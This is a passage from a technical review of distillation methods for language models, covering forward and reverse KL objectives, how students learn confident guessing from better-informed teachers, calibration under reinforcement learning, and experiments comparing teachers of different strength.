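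With the clean teacher, every on-policy method did much better than SFT, and the best reached about 40%. The student is much smaller than the teacher, so misspecification may account for part of that gap. With the noisy teacher, SFT took the student from 9.09% to 0%. This is absolute damage, but from text that no developer would knowingly use. Two standard forms of on-policy distillation also ended at 0%, so training on the student's own text did not by itself prevent the damage. Students trained with NAIL rose above their starting level. They could improve because a higher temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens by probability, so the teacher's most probable token stays the same and enough queries can reveal it.

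### Forward and reverse KL divergence

When a student can't match its teacher, it matters how one measures the mismatch. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over traces, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × log(P(y)/Q(y)).

The order matters because KL(P‖Q) is an average over samples from P. Forward KL is KL(teacher‖student), an average over the teacher's traces. It is large if the student gives very low probability to something the teacher often writes. Reverse KL is KL(student‖teacher), an average over the student's traces. It is large if the student often writes something the teacher almost never would. SFT minimizes forward KL, because the average log loss on the teacher's traces is forward KL plus a constant. On-policy distillation commonly uses reverse KL.

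Suppose a teacher solves half its problems with method A and half with method B. One time in a million, it mixes the two and fails to solve the problem. The student is too small to keep the methods apart, so it can either use only method A or try to use both and often switch from one to the other partway through a problem.

| Student | Method A | Method B | Muddle | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
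| Sticks to one method | nearly 100% | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Attempts both | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.7 | 6.2 |

Forward KL selects the student that attempts both methods, and reverse KL selects the one that sticks to method A. If both methods work and muddles always fail, the first student solves half the problems and the second solves nearly all of them. A student that used only method A before SFT would lose half its accuracy, even though nearly every trace it trained on was correct. This would be absolute damage from a good teacher, and it would happen without slips or long traces. The example is artificial, though, and a real student may have enough capacity to learn both methods.

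### What each objective converges to

Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, work out where each objective leads when a student learns from several teachers. The result is also relevant to a single teacher, because training often keeps the student close to its starting policy, which they treat as a second teacher. This simplification fits best when training is short or the developer deliberately restrains it, since plain SFT has no term that keeps the student near its starting policy.

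Forward KL leads to the weighted arithmetic mean of the teachers' probabilities, so the student behaves as if it picked a teacher at random for each question and imitated that one. Reverse KL leads to the weighted geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1, which is high only for responses to which all the teachers assign reasonably high probability.

Suppose there are ten possible responses, and the starting student gives the correct one a probability of 99%. The new teacher has no information about the question and gives each response 10%. If the student has a weight of 90%, the correct response gets 90% under the arithmetic mean (forward KL) and 98% under the geometric mean (reverse KL). Reverse KL therefore preserves existing knowledge better in this case, but forward KL does better when the student's starting probability is below about 76%.

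Reverse KL is more fragile if the new teacher is badly wrong. If the new teacher gives the correct response a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the geometric mean falls to about 38%, because one near-zero factor shrinks the whole product. The arithmetic mean can't fall below 89%, because the confident party contributes that much by itself.

Reverse KL can also lead to a wrong beginning on long responses. In an example by Di and colleagues, each response is a string of a's and b's, and the correct first letter is a. An expert with a weight of 90% starts with a 99% of the time. After an a it continues with a 99% of the time at every step, but after a b it chooses at random. The other teacher always chooses at random. Their formulas give these probabilities of starting correctly:

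| Length of response | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 98% |
| 40 | 94% | 85% |
| 100 | 94% | 11% |

Averaging with the random teacher raises each of the expert's probabilities to the power 0.9, which increases small probabilities relative to large ones. A 100-letter response that starts with b can continue in 2⁹⁹ ways. Each is extremely improbable, but together they gain enough probability to outweigh the correct beginning. The all-a response is still the most probable single response, but a student that samples its text will rarely write it.

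It isn't clear how much this affects actual training. The reversal occurs at the exact optimum over whole responses, where the choice of the first token takes all later tokens into account. Sriraman and colleagues used an implementation that treats the text so far as fixed and adjusts only the next token. In this example, it would lead to 98% at every length.

### Who has to write the text?

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) show in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* that reverse KL doesn't require student-written data, even though it is an average over the student's own traces. They consider who writes the traces separately from what the teacher reveals about them, and allow for a student that can't represent the teacher.

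If the teacher reveals its probabilities for every possible next token, teacher-written and student-written traces allow equally good guarantees. In both cases the student's reverse KL is at most of order

B × (L + log(M/δ)/n),

where L is the reverse KL of the best available student, and B limits how much rare, very badly matched traces can contribute. H is absent from the formula but can return through B. If the reverse KL at each token can be as large as G, B may have to be as large as G × H.

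When the only feedback available is the teacher's probability for each token written, teacher-written traces can be far more informative than student-written ones, because they tend to contain tokens to which the teacher gives high probability. A student scored only on its own tokens may learn that they are poor without ever sampling the right one. In the worst case, the extra data needed grows almost in proportion to the size of the vocabulary. Thinking Machines' form of on-policy distillation uses this limited feedback.

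Unlike ordinary SFT, the method that achieves the guarantee on teacher-written traces adds up the reverse KL at each token of a trace and caps the total at 1. It needs the cap because the teacher's traces reach situations that the student would never get into by itself, where a large mismatch does no harm.

Student-written traces can mislead in a similar way. Liu and colleagues describe a good student that has a serious weakness in a situation it rarely enters, and a bad student that enters this situation all the time. If training starts with the bad student and scores both on the bad student's text, the good one looks worse, and training with common on-policy objectives never switches to it. More rounds don't help because the bad student keeps writing the text. Giving less weight to text that the student being scored would seldom have written fixes this.

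These results need not conflict with the exponential advantage of on-policy queries in the noisy-expert model, because the two use different targets. Liu and colleagues measure the student against the teacher as it is, slips included, while Sriraman and colleagues measure it against the clean expert behind the slips. Repeated queries can average out random errors but not consistent ones, so which comparison fits depends on which kind the teacher makes.

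Training a student on its own traces also requires the teacher's token probabilities or its next step at each point. A developer who runs the teacher can read its token probabilities, but one who buys text from another company's model often can't. Human experts have no token probabilities, and asking one for the next step at every point in thousands of student-written traces would be extremely expensive. Training on expert-written reasoning therefore usually means learning from a fixed set of finished traces, which does nothing to reduce the problems of misspecification and slips.

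## When the demonstrator knows things the student does not

Finished solutions skip steps, and they also leave out the knowledge the expert used to choose each step, such as a fact remembered from a textbook or a similar problem solved years ago. A student that imitates the expert's choices without that knowledge is guessing, and it learns to state its guesses in the expert's confident tone.

### Why imitation teaches confident guessing

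Suppose each problem of a certain type requires one of four lemmas, and an expert always knows which one. The expert therefore writes "By Lemma C, ..." and never "I'm not sure which lemma applies". The four lemmas look equally likely to the student.

The student's loss is lowest when it gives each of the four lemmas a probability of 25% and expressions of doubt a probability close to zero, since the expert's solutions never contain them. After training, the student names a lemma as confidently as the expert does but is right a quarter of the time.

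More generally, let h stand for whatever the teacher knows and the student doesn't. Let π_T(a | x, h) be the probability that the teacher takes step a, given the text so far, x, and the hidden knowledge h. The student sees only x, and the policy with the lowest average loss is

π_S(a | x) = Σ P(h | x) × π_T(a | x, h),

where the sum runs over all possible values of h. This is an average over everything the teacher might have known, like the average that forward KL produces for several teachers. In effect, the student makes up a value of h, according to how plausible each one is given x, and then acts as if it had seen it.

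*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves a version of this for reasoning models whose teacher is a copy of the student that also sees a worked solution. It shows that some of the loss remains however many solutions the student trains on. The remaining loss is the mutual information between the teacher's step and the hidden knowledge h, which measures how much better one could predict the step if one knew h. For the four lemmas, it is log 4, or about 1.39 per choice.

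The student's token probabilities are accurate in this example, since each lemma is right 25% of the time. But a reader sees only the text the student writes, which sounds certain.

Imitation also teaches the student to seek help as often as the expert does. If the expert looks up a formula in 2% of problems, the student learns to do so in about 2%, even if it needs to in 40%. Conversely, a student that knows more than the expert may learn to look up things it already knows. The developer can't detect either problem from the training loss.

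The hidden knowledge can also be a result that the expert works out silently, as in the example of 98 × 102. An expert who recognizes 8,633 may write "8,633 = 89 × 97" without showing any work. The student has the same information, because the number determines its factors. But if the student can't find them in one step, imitation teaches it to write down a plausible factorization immediately instead of trying the 24 primes up to 89, which would give the right answer.

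Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, cite several people for the conjecture that training a model on facts it hasn't already learned leads it to make things up. The earliest is Leo Gao in 2021. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued for this view in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley. The Decoder reported that one of his examples was the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" Training on the answer, "Solo", teaches a model to state what it has stored if it learned the answer earlier, but to produce an answer anyway if it didn't. The people who write training data usually can't tell whether the model has the answer. Schulman expected the same problem when developers train a small model on a larger one's answers, as many were then doing with ChatGPT's.

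Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that copying a model's refusals is risky too. If the teacher says "I don't know" about things the student does know, the student may learn to withhold correct answers.

### Two earlier versions of the problem

Robotics researchers call a related failure causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a student that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the student learns to brake when it is on, and on the road it fails to brake for pedestrians. A student that can't see the dashboard drives better. In a driving simulator, students that also saw the car's recent path predicted held-out human driving better than students that didn't, but they covered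 about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. The students had enough information, but the recordings didn't reveal the expert's reasons for acting. Asking the expert what to do in well-chosen situations can reveal those reasons, as can trying different policies and comparing their rewards. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), causal confusion remains a hazard, and the known fixes either work for only one form of it or require expensive queries to the expert. Written solutions may contain similar misleading cues. An expert who writes "it is easy to check that" has usually checked, but a student could copy the phrase without checking anything.

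Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe what happens after the guess. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize. A model trained on the expert's choices lacks this information, so it picks a box at random. But the opened box always contained the prize in the training data, so the model then predicts the prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. The same could happen with the lemmas. After writing "By Lemma B", the student continues as if an expert had chosen Lemma B, and experts' solutions contain no examples of giving up on a lemma. A larger model or more recordings would not remove this bias, though it becomes negligible if later observations reveal the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues also simulated an expert choosing among five slot machines.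 A clone that treated its own earlier choices as the expert's tended to repeat them and often settled on the wrong machine.

### Experiments on facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a Google model, using short factual questions. They asked the model each question many times, with different example questions in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

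The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the team stopped training at the point of best performance on held-out questions, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they had done almost no harm. With longer training it learned them all, and its test accuracy fell almost linearly with the number of unknown facts it had learned. Fitting a training set of only unknown facts would lower accuracy by about 8 percentage points, while fitting one of only known facts would raise it by about 7. The effect was weaker but still present on kinds of questions absent from the training data.

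These results do not prove that the model had learned to guess. After long training on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on the facts it had known best was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. A model that guessed only when it didn't know the answer should still have gotten those questions right. Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2026 that new facts interfere with how the model stores old ones, which seems a better explanation for the drop on the best-known facts.

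Another experiment by Gekhman and colleagues fits the guessing explanation better. They took a training set in which half the facts were unknown and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right, and training it for longer did not reduce its accuracy on the questions it answered. When trained on the original answers, the model answered every question, and its accuracy fell from 43% to 39% with longer training.

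Gekhman and colleagues used one model and one-line answers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, studied ordinary training data for chat assistants, in which a single answer may contain a dozen claims. Their method, Recall Rewrite, removes the claims that the student doesn't know:

1. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, splits each training answer into separate claims and picks out those that require knowledge.
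2. For each of these claims, it writes five questions whose answers would reveal whether the student knows it.
3. The student, before any fine-tuning, answers each question twice.
4. The claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it.
5. GPT-5-mini rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

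For Qwen3-4B-Base, about 79% of the claims that required knowledge passed the test. The team fine-tuned one copy of this model on the 3,468 original answers and another on the 3,468 rewritten ones. They then asked both copies for biographies of 500 people and, for the WildHalu test, descriptions of 500 entities of many kinds. An automatic fact-checker compared each claim with Wikipedia or web search results.

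| Test | Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Biographies | Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
| WildHalu | Original | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% |
| WildHalu | Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% |

By these figures, the number of unsupported claims in the biographies fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, but the number of supported claims also halved, and the new model refused to describe half of the people. Most of the refusals were for people and things that the ordinary model made false claims about, but the new model sometimes refused to describe well-known entities too. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing, where there was no fact to get wrong.

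Becker and colleagues also tested an older method that replaces the training answers to factual questions with text the student wrote itself. In the biographies, 34.0% of claims were supported, a slightly lower share than with the original answers, since a model's own text can also contain false claims.

Removing claims also changes how many refusals the training data contains, so the main comparison can't show that unknown claims cause the errors. Becker and colleagues therefore ran another test in which every training set used the same prompts and contained 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed only in which of the claims that required knowledge stayed in the answers.

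| Share of known claims in training | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: claims supported | WildHalu: refusals | WildHalu: claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 97 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 45 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 22 | 79.0% |

This is the best evidence here for the guessing argument, mainly because of the refusals. All three models trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other answers stayed within its knowledge went on to refuse often when asked about obscure people. Presumably the other two had also seen hundreds of examples of answering confidently without knowing. In this test, the share of supported claims hardly differed between 50% and 0%, so removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little. The test used only one base model, and the answers in the 100% set contained more claims on average (16.5, compared with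 12.6 in the 0% set), which could also have affected the results.

### A missing inference is not a missing fact

If a student has never come across someone's date of birth, it can't work it out by reasoning. The best it can do is say that it doesn't know or look it up. In the lemma example, though, the student could try each lemma on a small case and see which one works. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) draws a similar distinction from robotics. A teacher's extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives, as when a student with only a camera imitates a driver that knows the exact position of every car, but harmful if the student has to assume it. A language model also perceives its own writing, so in principle it can reconstruct anything it can work out by writing out its reasoning.

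The problem is less serious for reasoning in one way, because a student that doesn't know which lemma applies can still find out by testing several. But to do that it has to write something like "I'm not sure which lemma applies, so let me test them", and imitating the expert makes that sentence improbable. This loss is more serious in a proof than in a factual answer, where expressing doubt only prevents an error, because in a proof it can also lead to the correct solution. If the student picked the right lemma 80% of the time by testing them before training, and 25% of the time after learning to name one immediately, then training on entirely correct solutions would have left it worse at choosing lemmas than it was before.

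Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, ran an experiment that comes close to isolating this effect. They used a single model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, as both teacher and student. It wrote 800 correct solutions to mathematics problems without help, and another 800 correct ones after seeing a solution. The teacher was no more capable in the second case, only better informed. Fine-tuning the original model on each set gave these results:

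| Test | Before training | Trained on unaided solutions | Trained on solutions written with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

In a sample of 100 problems, words like "wait", "maybe" and "check" appeared about 180 times per response when the model worked alone and 9 times when it could see a solution. Its responses were also shorter when it could see a solution, at about 2,000 tokens compared with 12,000, so both learning to stop early and learning to express less doubt may have hurt the student's performance.

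Two further experiments suggest that the expressions of doubt matter in themselves. Kim and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning while penalizing ten such words, and its performance fell, though by less than with a teacher that saw the solution. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), by several of the same researchers, fine-tuned four models on their own reasoning with expressions of uncertainty suppressed, and all four got worse at AIME 2024. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 50% to 30%, and Qwen3-8B-Base from 16.7% to 3.3%, or from five problems to one. Neither experiment can completely separate the effect of the words from the effect of the checking that usually follows them.

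Students sometimes refer to information that only the teacher had. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), students that had learned from a teacher with access to solutions wrote phrases like "the given solution" when tested with only the question.

The student's ability affects how large the gap is. Hossain and colleagues cut off student attempts that had ended in a wrong answer and had the model continue from that point, with or without seeing a correct solution. A 1.7-billion-parameter model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 67% and 50%. The larger model could work out more by itself, so a teacher that saw the solution had less of an advantage over it.

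Giving the teacher extra information can even be worse than giving it none. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, used on-policy distillation with a copy of the student as the teacher. The copy ran in thinking mode, but it wrote no reasoning and only scored the student's tokens. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters, answering without a separate thinking phase, did 15.2 and 8.6 points better when the copy had seen only the problem than when it had also seen the solution.

 

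When the students could use a thinking phase in the test, the differences were small and mixed. Having the solution helped the copy solve hard problems but didn't reliably help it notice mistakes. Even with the solution, it flagged at most about a quarter of the passages that contained an error. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* that the reported gains from such teachers do not consistently extend to unseen problems.

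Better-informed teachers can still be useful when the test resembles the training data. Kim and colleagues note that the same kind of training made answers to chemistry questions shorter and more accurate. Those questions came from only six main types, so the student had little need to explore. A student that must handle unfamiliar problems does need to explore. So would an overseer, because otherwise it might claim that a proof has a flaw as confidently as the expert does, without having found one.

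### Can reinforcement learning restore calibration?

The usual reply is that reinforcement learning can repair the damage, because it scores the student's own answers and a wrong guess earns less than a right one. Whether this teaches the student to admit ignorance depends on the reward. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. A student that is right with probability p gains from guessing whenever

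p > c/(1 + c).

The usual reward in mathematics has no penalty for wrong answers (c = 0), so even a guess with a 25% chance of being right earns more on average than an honest refusal. With c = 1, guessing earns more only when that chance is above 50%. Goldberg suggests penalizing wrong answers strongly, but warns that such rewards are hard to get right and that the student may learn to refuse too often.

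For reasoning, the ordinary reward can be enough. If testing the lemmas raises the student's success rate from 25% to 80%, reinforcement learning favors the attempts that include the tests, even though it never rewards doubt directly. This fits Kim and colleagues' results, in which reinforcement learning on the final answer slightly increased their model's use of words like "wait" and "maybe", and its AIME 2024 score rose from 54.7% to 56.0%.

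A reward can reinforce better behavior only if the student sometimes produces it. If a student trained by imitation never writes "I don't know" or "let me test this", there are no such responses to reward, so Goldberg proposes teaching these phrases by imitation first. Many developers also penalize the student for moving away from its starting policy, which discourages changes in confidence as much as any other change.

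Outside mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from human raters or a model trained on their preferences, and either can be wrong, especially about unfamiliar examples. Schulman acknowledged in the lecture that raters may lack the information to check a claim and tend to approve of what sounds right. The reward models OpenAI used at the time predicted which of two answers a rater would prefer, but gave no useful measure of how much better the preferred answer was. A student trained on such a signal can't learn exactly when a guess is worth the risk.

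Becker and colleagues found mixed results when they measured OLMo 3, whose developers published versions from several stages of training. In the biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 30.7% after SFT to 45.7% after training on preferences between pairs of answers, and to 51.8% after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. Refusals rose from 9 to 200 and then to 229, so most of the change came before the reinforcement learning. On WildHalu, the share barely moved, from 77.9% to 78.5%. Recall Rewrite, applied to the same base model without any reinforcement learning, reached 82.7% on WildHalu and 47.3% in the biographies, although it used different training data. Becker and colleagues did not test whether the two approaches work better together.

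## Experiments that vary the strength of the teacher

If a student can't represent a strong teacher's policy, or lacks knowledge the teacher relies on, it should sometimes learn more from a weaker teacher. Training the same student on different teachers' solutions to the same problems tests this directly.

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) did this with ten students from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. All ten were "Instruct" models, which their developers had already trained to answer questions. The training problems came from the 7,500-problem training set of MATH, a collection of competition-style problems. Each comparison excluded problems that either teacher got wrong. The team tested the students on five benchmarks, from grade-school word problems to olympiad questions.

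The first comparison was between long and short traces from two models of the same size. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long traces with second thoughts and changes of direction, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short, direct solutions. The second comparison was between a large teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and a small one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. These are the average scores, in percent, for eight of the students:

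| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
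| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short traces, and all five larger ones did better with long traces. Li and colleagues call this the Small Model Learnability Gap. The effect on the smallest students looks real, because on MATH, which has thousands of test problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 41.6% after training on long traces and 52.3% after training on short ones.

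The evidence about teacher size is weaker. Only the three smallest students did better with the small teacher. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, most of the 3.5-point difference comes from one 40-problem competition, where the large teacher's student solved five fewer problems. When the team repeated the comparison with Gemma and Llama teachers, teacher size changed these three students' averages by less than 2 points.

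These results show relative damage, because they compare teachers with each other. Li and colleagues don't report what any student scored before training, so their results can't establish absolute damage, though one comparison hints at it. After training on the large teacher's traces, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 25.6%, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B averaged 32.8%. An 8-billion-parameter model would normally score higher before training than a 3-billion-parameter one from the same developer, so this training probably made the larger model worse. But the larger model did just as badly with the small teacher, so the teacher's strength doesn't seem to be the reason.

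Mixing harder and easier traces worked better than training on either kind alone. With one long trace for every four short ones, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9%. With one large-teacher trace for every four from the small teacher (here, the student model itself), it averaged 45.8%. The team found that 20% was the best share for the harder traces by comparing averages on the same five benchmarks, which may make these figures slightly too high. The student's answers averaged about 3,400 tokens after training on long traces, 600 after short ones and 1,200 after the long-short mixture. Answers after the mixture also retained some of the exploration of alternatives found in the long traces.

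### Eleven teachers and five students

A rule such as "small students need small teachers" would be convenient, but it doesn't hold up well with more teachers. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* paired eleven reasoning models with five base models, 55 pairs in all, and averaged each result over three sets of traces from the teacher. These are some of the average scores on four mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

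| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 22.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 33.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 33.3 |

The smallest student, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 4.6 points higher with an 8-billion-parameter teacher than with DeepSeek-R1, which is over 80 times larger. The largest student, Qwen3-14B, did about as well with a 4-billion-parameter teacher as with DeepSeek-R1. Across all teacher-student pairs, the teacher's size had almost no relation to the student's score (an average rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 would mean the same order). The teacher's own accuracy correlated only weakly with it (0.23).

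### Measuring how well a trace suits a student

Since the teacher's strength is a poor predictor of how well the student will do, researchers have looked for a better one that they can measure before training. An obvious candidate is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's text. The student's surprisal at a token is its −log probability, which is also the loss that SFT reduces. A low average surprisal means that the trace is already close to what the student would write.

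Low surprisal turns out to be a poor guide, because a trace that the student could have written itself has little to teach it. The 55-pair study proposes to combine surprisal with rank, which is 1 plus the number of tokens that the student considers more probable than the one in the trace. The rank-surprisal ratio of a trace is

Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ surprisal,

where both sums run over all its tokens. A lower ratio is better. Three tokens show how this works:

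| Student's probability | Rank | Surprisal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.11 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.01% | 500, counted as 100 | 9.2 | 10.9 |

The student would probably have written the first token anyway, and the third is unlike anything it would write. The second gets the best ratio because it is one of the student's likely choices, but not its usual one. The ratio therefore favors traces that make the student do things it already partly knows how to do.

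For each student, the team ranked the eleven teachers by this ratio and by the student's score after training. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.49 when ranking by average surprisal. The correlation falls to 0.70 if the cap is 50 instead of 100, or if there is no cap. With only eleven teachers per student, some of the 0.86 may come from a formula that happens to suit these particular models.

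A second experiment gives better evidence that the ratio is useful. For each problem, the team had 33 traces, three from each teacher, and trained the student on the one with the lowest ratio. Qwen3-14B reached 78.6%, compared with 70.2% when trained on randomly chosen traces, and four of the five students did slightly better than with their best single teacher. First discarding the traces with wrong answers did not improve the results. For four students, choosing the traces with the lowest surprisal was only slightly better than choosing at random, and for the fifth it was slightly worse.

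Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, do use the student's loss to choose a teacher, but they measure it on text that contains no reasoning:

1. Ask each candidate teacher to explain in its own words what a problem is asking.
2. Give the student the problem, and compute its average surprisal over the first 100 tokens of the explanation, as if this were the start of its own answer.
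3. Average over many problems, and choose the teacher with the lowest result.

Every explanation is meant to have the same content, so the loss should reflect only how familiar the teacher's way of writing is. The team tested this with six teachers and one student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which trained on 1,000 problems from each. The higher a teacher's loss on the explanations, the worse the student did. Its average accuracy ranged from 14.5% with GPT-OSS-120B to 43.6% with QwQ-32B, and was 14.7% with the newer Qwen3.6-27B.

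The last two results look like absolute damage, although Jin and colleagues give no score for the untrained student on these tests. Their students scored 42.1% and 34.6% on MATH500, a sample of 500 MATH problems. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the same model scored at least 63% on MATH with every teacher. The two teams' different prompts seem unlikely to account for a difference of over 20 points.

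The same measurement fails on the teachers' actual solutions, where the student's loss on the opening had no clear relation to its accuracy after training. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus had the highest loss of the six teachers and produced the second-best student. Jin and colleagues warn against removing steps that are unfamiliar to a student, because these may be the teacher's best contributions, such as an unexpected way to split up a problem. They did not test this, but the poor results from choosing low-surprisal traces in the 55-pair study are consistent with it.

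The difficulty is that an odd phrase, which teaches the student nothing about mathematics, raises the loss just as a new idea does.

### DeepSeek-R1 against gpt-oss

Two teachers of about equal strength can produce very different students. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b for the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems and kept only the traces with correct answers. They trained four base models on each teacher's traces and tested them on five benchmarks.

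The students fitted DeepSeek-R1's traces much better. Their average loss per token fell to between 0.2 and 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for the gpt-oss traces. Yet they did better on new problems when trained on the gpt-oss traces. Three of them averaged about 5 points more than when trained on DeepSeek-R1's, and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.5% compared with 29.5%. Training for up to three times as many steps did not eliminate the difference, and neither did letting the students write answers up to three times as long.

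The lower loss is partly an artifact of averaging. DeepSeek-R1's traces contain more routine tokens, such as the digits in a simple calculation, which the student predicts almost perfectly. The losses were much closer on the words that mark a change of direction or a conclusion, at about 1.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.8 for gpt-oss. So a developer can't tell which teacher is better by comparing training losses.

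To find out what the students had learned, the team used another model to label the steps in the traces. In DeepSeek-R1's traces, 33% of the steps proposed a new idea and 62% developed the current one, compared with 23% and 75% for gpt-oss. DeepSeek-R1 followed one proposal immediately with another 53% of the time, while gpt-oss did so 34% of the time. The students learned their teachers' patterns, and those trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces sometimes returned to ideas they had already abandoned.

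Li, Xi and colleagues then tested whether this jumping between ideas does harm. They ranked DeepSeek-R1's traces by the share of steps that contain words like "Perhaps" or "Alternatively". Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4% after training on all the traces, 59.6% on the half with the lowest share of such steps, and 56.2% on the half with the highest. Removing the longest fifth of the traces lowered the average to 54.5%, so the benefit did not come from shorter traces. But the filter recovered only 2.2 points of the 5.3-point gap between the two teachers, and the rest remains unexplained.

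Second thoughts in a trace are useful when they check a doubtful step. Kim and colleagues found that suppressing words like "wait" and "maybe" made students worse. In the 55-pair study, a simple score that rewards length and words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore" picked better traces than random choice did for all five students. Repeatedly starting new ideas without following up the earlier ones probably doesn't help.

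More puzzlingly, *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* found the opposite order, with DeepSeek-R1 the better teacher for all five students, by 7 to 13 points. The amount of data may explain the difference. GPT-OSS-120B did badly as a teacher with 1,000 problems in Jin and colleagues' test and with 5,000 in the 55-pair study, but well with 500,000. Traces from the GPT-OSS models tend to be terse, and those of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B contain unusual phrases, such as "Check no extra trick". If the larger model writes in a similar way, a student with few examples may spend most of its training adapting to the style, while one with many has enough training left to learn from the reasoning.

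The results for Llama-3.1-8B, which was used in both studies, fit this explanation. With DeepSeek-R1 as its teacher, it averaged 28.1% after training on 5,000 problems and 29.5% after 500,000. With gpt-oss, it averaged 15.2% and 50.5%. These figures are only roughly comparable because the larger study used a somewhat harder set of benchmarks. The studies also differed in other ways, including whether they removed wrong answers, and nobody seems to have varied only the amount of data. If the explanation is right, though, a small trial could lead a developer to reject the teacher that would have been best for the full training run.

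### Imitating a search procedure

The teachers discussed so far differ from their students in size, training and style at once. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, avoid this by building the teacher out of the student. They trained a transformer with 680,000 parameters to solve Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box to a target. Their teacher combined this model with a search procedure that calls it many times.

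One procedure lets the model propose a move, estimates whether the puzzle can still be solved, and undoes bad moves. The other, A* search, keeps a list of positions and explores the most promising one next, using the model to decide which moves to consider. The team wrote out the steps of each search as text and trained a student of the same size to produce the whole search by itself.

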